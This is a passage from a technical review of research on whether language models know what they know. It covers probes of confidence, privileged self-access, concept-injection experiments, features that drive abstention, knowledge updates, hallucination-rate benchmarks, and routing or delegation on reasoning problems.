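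A stricter version compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does with probes. Difficulty is then identical, so only differences between the attempts can distinguish them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used 73 such pairs, and its probe ranked the correct attempt higher 74 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 64 to 83 percent. Token probabilities and question features did so 52 percent of the time. Question-time confidence always scores 50 percent on this test, because it is the same for both attempts. It has to be tested by comparing different problems of similar difficulty.

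Testing a confidence signal on randomly held-out questions does not show whether it works in new domains. Yax and colleagues held out whole categories, but the arithmetic categories were so similar that accuracy tracking still appeared to generalize. In a 2022 study, Anthropic researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

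Finally, consistent errors need their own score, because an average can hide them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions several times each. Its answers agree on 600 questions, and 540 of those are right. They disagree on the other 400, of which 100 are right. A signal that registers only agreement or disagreement has an AUROC of about 0.84 overall, but 0.5 on the 600 questions with agreement. Releasing every answer on which the model agrees with itself would release all 60 errors in that group. The developer has to calculate another signal's AUROC on those 600 questions to find out whether it would catch any of them.

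Signals trained on correctness can fail this test too. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases in which a model judged its wrong answer to be right or its right answer to be wrong. Probes trained on correct and incorrect answers often gave higher scores to the wrong answers the model judged right than to the right answers it judged wrong. In most training data the model's judgment matches the truth, so a probe can learn to detect the judgment and still appear to detect the truth.

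### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers say a model has privileged access if its internal states allow better predictions of its success than an outsider could make. This is a weaker claim than direct access. For example, a person's sense that a name is familiar is private, but it is only a cue to whether they know the answer. Finding privileged access would therefore be compatible with the inference claim. Finding none would count against direct access for recall, because models store different facts, and a monitor that detected those facts should provide information about its own model that outsiders lack.

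Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with recall and mathematics questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activity or another model's activity while reading the question. On the full test sets, the model's own activity had no consistent advantage. But the two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of recall questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions. Activity that predicted the other model's success was therefore a good substitute, which could have hidden any information found only in the model's own activity.

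When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity predicted its recall better than other models' activity did. In an extended test with four models, the average advantage in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 on two trivia sets. The advantage began about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later layers. In mathematics, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage at any depth.

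We would expect this asymmetry if a model can detect, when it reads the question, that it lacks a fact, but not that it will make a mistake later. But the advantage on recall is small, and the selection of questions exaggerates it. On questions where the models disagree, a sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that this one will fail, which puts outside probes at a disadvantage. In mathematics, the outside probes did as well despite this disadvantage. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The recall result also doesn't distinguish direct access from familiarity or partial retrieval, since all of these could differ between models.

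Experiments on other kinds of self-knowledge also conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted itself better than a second model trained on records of its behaviour did. *Strangers to Themselves* objects that the second model is a weak comparison because its training sample was limited. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but is not universal or reliable.

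Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about itself is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add that the model must also represent something about its own processing, such as the fact that it guessed an answer. They point out that a simple program that printed a warning whenever its internal activity passed a threshold might report accurately, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense.

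Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to earlier evidence for introspection. In one type of experiment, researchers sort sentences by the activity they cause in a model, and the model learns from examples to predict the categories. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the models. When they defined the categories by an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common category. The models could therefore have succeeded in the earlier experiments by reading the sentences, without access to their own activity.

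Another type of experiment rules out that explanation by changing the model's activity directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added patterns representing particular concepts to the activity of Claude models, which could sometimes report that this had happened and name the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54 percent of the injections, and neither model reported an injection in 80 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple". The models seemed to detect that something was unusual and then guess what it was.

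Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect even the injection itself. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its internal activity. Two models that had detected injections often reported these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. A general sense that something is odd would explain this, and would be a cue, as familiarity is.

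Confidence itself may have similar limits. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined a model's activity just before it answered. That activity explained much of the variation in the model's confidence but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After confidence was accounted for, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. The model acted on its confidence, but the study found no sign of a separate check on whether the answer was right.

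## Abstaining on factual questions

Developers have to train models to abstain. When a model trained only to predict text is asked what sport an unknown athlete plays, the most likely continuation names a sport. Later training teaches the chat version to decline such questions, which it can do only if its internal activity differs between names it has facts about and names it doesn't.

### Features that respond to known names

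Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for features that responded to one group and not the other.

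In the smaller model, one feature responded to real names, such as Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to made-up ones, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both responded this way across all four kinds of name. Such features were clearest in the middle layers.

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat model read 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often and led it to invent details about a nonexistent player. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer represent the "unknown" feature, it declined far fewer questions.

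The features also affect retrieval. Some parts of the network copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the question, where the model needs them to answer. These parts draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced how much they drew on even a well-known name.

Researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them, so the model declines unless it recognises something in the question.

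### How a familiar name leads to an invented fact

The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Their analysis suggests the following sequence:

1. The user's request activates the features for declining.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the features for known names, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's does.
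3. These features suppress the ones for declining, so the model begins to answer.
4. The model has no paper of his ready to name, but it associates him with deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible continuation.

No step in this sequence checks whether the model knows a paper by Karpathy. The model declined to answer when the researchers weakened the known-name features enough. It also declined when they asked about a less famous researcher without intervening on any features.

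This is similar to cue familiarity in the people who tried to recall the answer to 25 × 39 because they had often seen 25 + 39. In both cases, familiarity with part of the question is treated as knowledge of the answer. Ferrando's "known" feature responds even to a sentence in which someone mentions having watched *12 Angry Men*. That sentence contains no request for a fact, so the feature cannot depend on which fact the model needs. However, Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by how many facts the model could recall about them, not by how common they were in training, so their experiment does not separate familiarity with a name from a general sense of having facts about it.

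Neither kind of signal would guarantee that a particular fact is right. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, reports that the smaller Gemma model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. Changing the entity features still affects this wrong answer.

Interventions worked in both directions, which is good causal evidence that these features can change whether a model abstains. The evidence is weaker on how much they matter in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues added activity about twice as large as everything already present at that point in the network, and the effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The Anthropic researchers also needed changes much larger than the features' natural activity. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael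 Jordan. The Karpathy error illustrates the predicted failure, but a single case doesn't show how common it is.

After a model has decided to answer, its activations still contain some information about whether the answer will be correct. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. Among questions the model didn't decline, the feature's activation just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That figure pools questions about films, cities and songs, so it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the three.

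### What happens when a model learns new facts

When developers update a model's knowledge, its judgment of what it knows should change too. Fu and colleagues first used causal tracing to find where in the network that judgment forms. They corrupted the model's representation of a question's subject, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and measured how well the yes-or-no judgment recovered. Recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers in every size of Qwen2.5 model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier work had located facts in earlier layers.

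This order is consistent with a judgment that draws on partly retrieved facts, but does not show that the judgment is accurate. In one model that Fu and colleagues examined more closely, the late signal appeared whether the judgment was right or wrong. Late layers also prepare the next word, so a "yes" or "no" would probably show up there whatever it was based on.

Fu and colleagues then trained seven models on new trivia and tested them on other questions. The AUROC figures in the table measure how well each model judged, yes or no, whether it could answer. The last column shows the results after a second round of training, on the judgment itself.

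| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgment training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
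| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

AUROC fell in six of the seven models, but only the 3B model had a large drop, of 0.22. The two smallest models started near chance, so their AUROC had little room to fall. The size of the drop also varies between runs. In a separate experiment, the 7B model's AUROC fell by 0.14 instead of 0.04, while the 14B model's again did not fall.

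After learning new facts, the 7B model more often said it could not answer questions that it would have got right, while the 14B and 32B models more often said they could answer questions that they got wrong. A developer therefore can't correct for an update by always raising or always lowering the threshold.

Training the judgment afterwards raised AUROC above its starting value in every model, but the old threshold of 0.5 could still fail. At that threshold, the 14B model classified 79 percent of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer, up from 50 percent, even though its ranking of the questions improved.

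### Training the judgment along with the facts

Fu and colleagues' remedy has three stages. The first teaches the model facts while disturbing it as little as possible. The model writes its own answers, the program replaces only the wrong part, and training applies only to the answer. For example, if the model writes a paragraph attributing *Pride and Prejudice* to Charlotte Brontë, it learns to write "Jane Austen" at that point, and the rest of the paragraph does not affect training.

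The second stage uses snapshots of the model saved while it was learning. A separate set of added weights learns to predict whether each snapshot can answer a question. An early snapshot may fail on a question that a later one gets right, so the weights have to use something about the model's current state rather than just memorise which questions are easy.

In the third stage, the model writes a short line of reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then answers or explains why it can't. It earns 2 points for a justified "yes" with a correct answer and loses 2 for a "yes" with a wrong answer on a question it cannot answer. It earns half a point for a valid explanation for declining and loses 1 for declining a question it could have answered.

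On 1,000 trivia questions outside the training set, the Qwen2.5 7B model's AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.603 after the first stage, then rose to 0.770 after the second and 0.809 after the third. Accuracy rose only from 67 to 69 percent. The share of incorrectly answered questions that the model said it could answer fell from 68 to 43 percent, so an abstention rule would still let many errors through.

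The remedy matters mainly for models that change. EliCal, an existing method of training confidence, reached 0.810 on the original model without any update. It reached only 0.618 after the first stage, but Fu and colleagues used a version with much less training there, so the comparison is unfair to EliCal. Their sequential test, which taught the model three batches of facts in turn, is more convincing. They either kept the first judgment weights or retrained them each time. AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 with the fixed weights but stayed at about 0.80 with the retrained ones. By the third batch, the model with fixed weights approved 75 percent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 20 percent for the model with retrained weights.

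Even the trained judgment depends on misleading cues. Fu and colleagues placed short texts, none of which contained the answer, before 1,460 trivia questions.

| Text before the question | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Related sentences, true | 0.68 | 51% |
| Related sentences, false | 0.77 | 40% |

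Unrelated words made the model much less confident without making it less accurate, and false sentences made it more confident than true ones did. This resembles Koriat's finding that wrong fragments, like right ones, strengthen a feeling of knowing. This result is some of the most direct evidence for the inference claim in models, because the researchers changed the cue and confidence changed with it. They did not run the same test on the model before training, so the training may have created this sensitivity.

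### Fine-tuning for self-knowledge

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models on two separate prompts for each trivia question. One contained the question itself, and the other contained a question about whether the model knew the answer. The model judged itself without seeing its answer, so this tests its confidence based on the question alone.

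The training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. For each question, a copy earned 2 points if it said it knew the answer and then got it right, none if it said it knew and got it wrong, and 1 if it said it didn't know, whether or not its answer was right. Without a reward for correct answers, a model could score perfectly by answering everything wrongly and always saying it didn't know.

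Before training, Qwen2.5 3B labeled as known 23 percent of the questions it answered correctly and 15 percent of those it answered incorrectly. After training, these figures rose to 71 and 31 percent. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to about 0.75, roughly the same as the 1.5B and 7B models reached. The models also improved on a prompt they had not seen in training, which simply allowed them to reply "I don't know".

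The same test shows why simple agreement between judgment and correctness is misleading. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from late 2025, answered 93 percent of the questions correctly, and its judgments matched its results 91 percent of the time. But it labeled as known 97 percent of the questions it got right and 88 percent of those it got wrong, so its judgments gave little warning of an error.

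Park and colleagues also tried to rule out cue familiarity. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to judge whether it knew an answer. Its judgments about the fictional questions improved from a d′ of 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge them. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of about 1 means that a model labels as known 69 percent of the questions it gets right and 31 percent of those it gets wrong.

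This shows that better judgment can extend to newly learned facts, but the model may still have relied on familiarity. It had studied some of the fictional questions and not others, and it got about half of them right. If it had studied most of the questions it got right, recognising a question would have been a good cue that it knew the answer. A stronger test would make some fictional names familiar without teaching the facts about them, as Schunn and colleagues did with arithmetic problems.

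### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals, which makes it useful for studying abstention (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the benchmark, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

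Models have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, scores models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. The published scores imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, a rate of about 69 percent. They also imply that Carbon got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but it also guessed much more often. About a quarter of the answers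 it gave were wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten of Carbon's.

A model can have a low rate even if it can't separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The table compares four ways of deciding when to answer, for a model that would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The AUROC column uses the decision to answer as a yes-or-no confidence signal.

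| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 0.50 |
| Decline half at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Decline half using a useful signal | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that declines questions at random can cut its hallucination rate from 100 to 29 percent, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Most of the drop comes from answering fewer questions. The rate also counts every refusal as a question the model did not know, although it would have answered 30 of the 50 declined questions correctly.

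In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model with only one billion parameters is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it probably achieved this by declining to answer nearly every question. The net score reveals this, but it also deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which may not suit a hospital or a quiz app.

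Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Random refusals alone would have lowered accuracy, so something else improved, possibly discrimination, knowledge or both. To find out which, a tester would need to make each model answer every question and record its confidence separately.

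### When abstention on recall fails

A model may know a great deal about Michael Jordan without knowing the answer to "In which hospital was Michael Jordan born?" To test whether a confidence signal detects such gaps, the developer should ask several questions about each famous person, ranging from well-known facts to obscure ones, then calculate AUROC separately for each person and average the results. A signal that depends only on the name will assign nearly the same confidence to every question about Jordan, so its average AUROC will be close to 0.5, even if it separates famous people from obscure ones well.

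Many people answer "What is the largest desert in the world?" with the Sahara, but the Antarctic desert is larger. A model that has learned this mistake may repeat it every time. Fu and colleagues found 1,149 trivia questions that their model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its mean confidence was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they varied least, although only 31 questions were in the second group. This matches what Yax and colleagues found with trained confidence and what Koriat found with misleading questions. Developers can test a confidence signal by comparing its values on consistent wrong answers and equally consistent right ones. If the signal can't separate them, the developer needs an outside source, because asking the model again will produce the same answer.

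**Recently updated knowledge.** The answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" may change after an election. Even after a developer updates the model with the new name, the model's confidence may still reflect its state before the update. Fu and colleagues found this problem with a method that edits facts directly in the weights. Accuracy on 200 edited facts rose from 4 to 64 percent, but the AUROC for those facts fell from 0.59 to 0.55. After each update, the developer should measure accuracy, AUROC and errors at the current threshold, both on the changed facts and on facts that should have stayed the same. A model that hasn't been updated may give an outdated answer with high confidence, so a rule that sends questions about current office-holders to a search tool is safer than any confidence signal.

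A model may try to answer a question that rests on a false premise. "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no answer, because she won two. Her name and the prize are familiar, and the years 1903 and 1911 are easy to retrieve, so both familiarity and accessibility favour answering. Better overall discrimination may not solve this. On SelfAware, a test that includes unanswerable questions, Fu and colleagues' training raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.81, but the model also classed 30 percent of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer, up from 10 percent. A developer can check for this problem by pairing each false-premise question with a valid one that differs by a word or two, such as "In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" The model should answer 1911 to the valid question and decline or correct the other.

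## Deciding whether to attempt a reasoning problem

Question-time confidence could save more compute on reasoning problems than on factual questions, because each attempt uses more. A developer could use it to send a hard problem to a stronger model, allow more tokens for reasoning, or decline. In the step-error example, this signal would separate long problems from short ones, but would not help with problems that look equally difficult.

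### From trivia to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a signal learned from trivia also predicts success at mathematics. They recorded the activity of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each question. They then averaged the activity for the questions a model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The difference between the averages, w = μ₁ − μ₀, is a direction in the space of possible activity. A new question with activity h gets the score

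(h − μ) · w / |w|,

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. The higher the score, the more the activity resembles what came before correct answers.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the same trivia questions, without access to the model's activity. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction learned from trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia |
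|---|---|---|
| Other trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The direction transferred to most new kinds of fact much better than the text classifier did. It also transferred to arithmetic such as 531 × 955, which a model usually has to work out, so its use was not limited to recall. But it performed close to chance on school word problems.

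Despite that failure, the models' activity contained some information about whether they would solve word problems. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a new direction from GSM8K, it classified 65 to 67 percent of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for the trivia direction. These percentages presumably weight successes and failures equally, since otherwise always predicting failure would have scored 89 percent for one model. A direction trained and tested on Olympic medals, a recall task, scored about the same in five of the six models, at 64 to 68 percent.

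The experiment also provides little evidence about written derivations. The GSM8K prompt asked for a boxed whole number, and its three examples showed only final answers. The models solved between 11 and 44 percent of the problems, although the best can solve most GSM8K problems when they write out the steps. Without written steps, the experiment can't show whether a model's activity predicts a mistake in a particular step.

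### Probes trained on mathematics

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that signals available before a model starts answering can work for reasoning. They trained probes directly on a model's successes and failures at mathematics and programming, using its internal activity from before it wrote anything. They compared the probes with question length and with a classifier that used weighted word counts. The AUROCs below are averages over GSM8K, MATH and the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

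| Model | Success rate | Probe | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The Qwen rows are based on a single answer to each problem, and the GPT-OSS rows on the most common of five. In five of the six rows, the probe beat both simple baselines, so it was using more than the wording or length of the question. An AUROC of 0.84 is as good as most published values for factual questions. But the 2025 AIME has only 30 problems and counts for a third of each average, so small differences between rows may be noise.

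The probes may still have worked mainly by estimating difficulty. Counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 in the earlier example with short and long problems, and the problems in MATH also vary in difficulty, from routine exercises to competition problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the model's activity reflects difficulty for students or for the model itself, using about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

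Even so, probes trained on a model's results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did. Among people, group success rates usually predicted a person's results better than the person's own predictions did. But the equivalent group for a language model would be other language models, which may fail on the same problems for the same reasons. Outperforming the student ratings therefore doesn't show that the probes found information only the model has.

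GPT-OSS became less predictable as it reasoned for longer. From low to high effort, its success rate rose from 87 to 92 percent while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. We would expect this if more of the outcome depends on events during the derivation. But the model also failed on fewer and different problems at high effort, which could make the remaining failures harder to predict. A more flexible probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have been present in a form the simple probe could not use. However, the flexible probe was much worse than the simple one at predicting success rates, so it is uncertain whether it recovered that information.

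A developer can't assume that a probe fitted at one effort setting will work at another. How much the model writes is not a reliable substitute for a probe, because GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

### What routing requires

A router chooses among several models before any of them attempts the problem. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, use a rule that picks the model with the highest value of

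p − λc,

where p is the model's predicted chance of success, c is its cost, and λ sets how much the developer cares about cost. Suppose a small model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, while a large one has p = 0.90 and c = 1. At λ = 0.2, the small model wins by 0.78 to 0.70. At λ = 0.05, the large one wins by 0.85 to 0.795.

This rule requires calibration as well as discrimination. If the small model's real chance of success is 0.60, its value at λ = 0.2 is 0.58, and the router should have picked the large model.

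Paganelli and colleagues found this kind of failure when they changed the language of the problems. They translated 3,000 MATH problems from English into nine other languages and tested eight model configurations. Probes trained on English still ranked problems usefully in the other languages, but their probabilities became less accurate. Spreading the same number of training examples across all ten languages cut expected calibration error by 38 to 69 percent. With these probes, the router's success rate was 0.7 percent higher than if it had always used the best model, at a 13 percent lower estimated cost.

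In the main routing test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, processed each question, and separate probes used its activity to predict whether each candidate model would succeed. A useful router therefore doesn't need access to the activity of the models it chooses between. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that, in mathematics, a model's own activity had no consistent advantage over another model's.

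Lugoloobi and colleagues report larger savings, with a router that matched the best single model on MATH at up to 70 percent lower cost. How much a router saves depends on the available models and the confidence signal. Suppose a strong model solves 92 percent of problems, and a cheap model solves 85 percent at a tenth of the cost. Sending a random half of the problems to each would solve 88.5 percent at 55 percent of the strong model's cost. A developer should compare a router with random splits like this one, and with a split by question length, before crediting the savings to its confidence signal.

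### Leaving the choice to the model

A router makes the decision from outside the model. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models make good decisions themselves. (He is not the Rakefet Ackerman who studies human reasoning.) His Delegate Game has three stages:

1. The model answers every question in a baseline test, which shows which ones it gets right.
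2. A prompt shows it 50 other questions from the same set, with its own answers and a record of which ones an invented teammate got right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers as possible for the team.

A model with useful confidence should delegate more of the questions it got wrong in the baseline test than of the questions it got right. Nobody asks it to state its confidence, so it can't succeed just by repeating what people usually say about hard questions. It could still delegate questions that merely look hard.

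Early results contradicted the prediction that recall is easier to judge than reasoning. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report, found that 8 of 11 models had an above-chance gain in accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning. Only two had such a gain on the factual questions in SimpleQA.

But the GPQA questions were multiple choice, while the SimpleQA questions required short answers. To separate the effect of answer format from that of question type, the researchers added answer options to the factual questions and removed them from the science questions. Several models that had failed on the factual questions then succeeded, and the science questions became much harder to delegate well. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from the answer format.

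Format matters partly because a gain in accuracy depends on more than confidence. Models often changed their answers between the baseline test and the game. A guess among four options is right about a quarter of the time, but a guessed short answer is almost always wrong. Some models also delegated far too much or too little. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o delegated too rarely and Claude 3 Haiku too often, so neither gained accuracy, whatever confidence information it had. When the interim report instead measured the correlation between a model's choices and its baseline results, the differences between question sets mostly disappeared.

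The final study covered 17 models and all four question sets. Ackerman calculated the partial correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game, after accounting for features such as topic, question length and rated difficulty. This correlation was never higher than 0.3. The difference between factual and reasoning questions was not significant (P = 0.32), nor was the difference between formats (P = 0.08).

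Suppose a model can answer half the questions and delegates half. Ignoring the adjustment for question features, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it keeps 65 percent of the questions it can answer and 35 percent of those it can't, for an AUROC of 0.65. Many models did worse.

The study is good evidence that these models do not choose much better on recall questions than on reasoning questions. The two multiple-choice sets were similarly difficult, with average accuracy of about 48 percent on both. But a P value of 0.32 does not show that the models choose equally well on both kinds of question. The adjustment may also have removed some of the recall advantage, because a question's topic is a cue to whether the model knows the answer. And the models generally answered the multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the result may not apply to problems with long written derivations.

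For models that provide token probabilities, Ackerman also used a more sensitive measure, which compared delegation with how widely a model had spread its probability across the options in the baseline test. The highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5, again with no significant difference between facts and reasoning (P = 0.59). This suggests that the models used their uncertainty somewhat better than the first measure indicated, but their uncertainty only imperfectly tracked whether their answers were correct.

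The models also relied on misleading cues, which made up nearly 30 percent of the question features that predicted delegation. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Newer models tended to do better, and the newest in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may be better at choosing when to delegate.

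### Asking for a rating before solving

Before the models tried to solve a problem, Cao and colleagues asked them for a gut-feeling rating between 0 and 1, with a short reason, and forbade any calculation or partial answer. They first tested these ratings on 100 problems in text, code and images. The table shows AUROCs for four of the nine models.

| Model | Rating before solving | Rating after solving |
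|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Ratings made before solving were therefore useful on reasoning problems, and Gemini's were better before solving than after. But each figure comes from only 100 problems, and pooling text, code and images may have inflated the figures.

The ratings were usually too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the researchers' tests of discrimination and calibration, and they used it to test their program for deciding when to try again.

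That program improved accuracy, but it is much less clear how much the early rating contributed. On a separate sample of 100 problems, Cao and colleagues removed one rating at a time:

| Ratings used | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 47% | 2.58 |
| Only after solving | 45% | 2.83 |
| Only before solving | 42% | 3.06 |
| None (one attempt) | 44% | 1 |

Adding the early rating to the later one produced two more correct answers, which could easily be chance, since the 95 percent interval for the full program runs from 37 to 57 percent. The early rating may have helped more with deciding when to stop. First attempts that the program accepted were right 77 percent of the time with both ratings and 66 percent with only the later one. The early rating alone did slightly worse than no program.

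The program also attempts every problem at least once, so it never uses the early rating to decide whether to begin. To test the rating for that purpose, a developer would need to let the program decline or defer problems before any attempt, then count how many of those the model would have solved.

### Knowing the facts but combining them wrongly

Some reasoning problems need only one or two facts and a short inference. A model might judge its chances of solving such a problem by whether it knows the facts, and be wrong about whether it will combine them correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make this kind of mistake.

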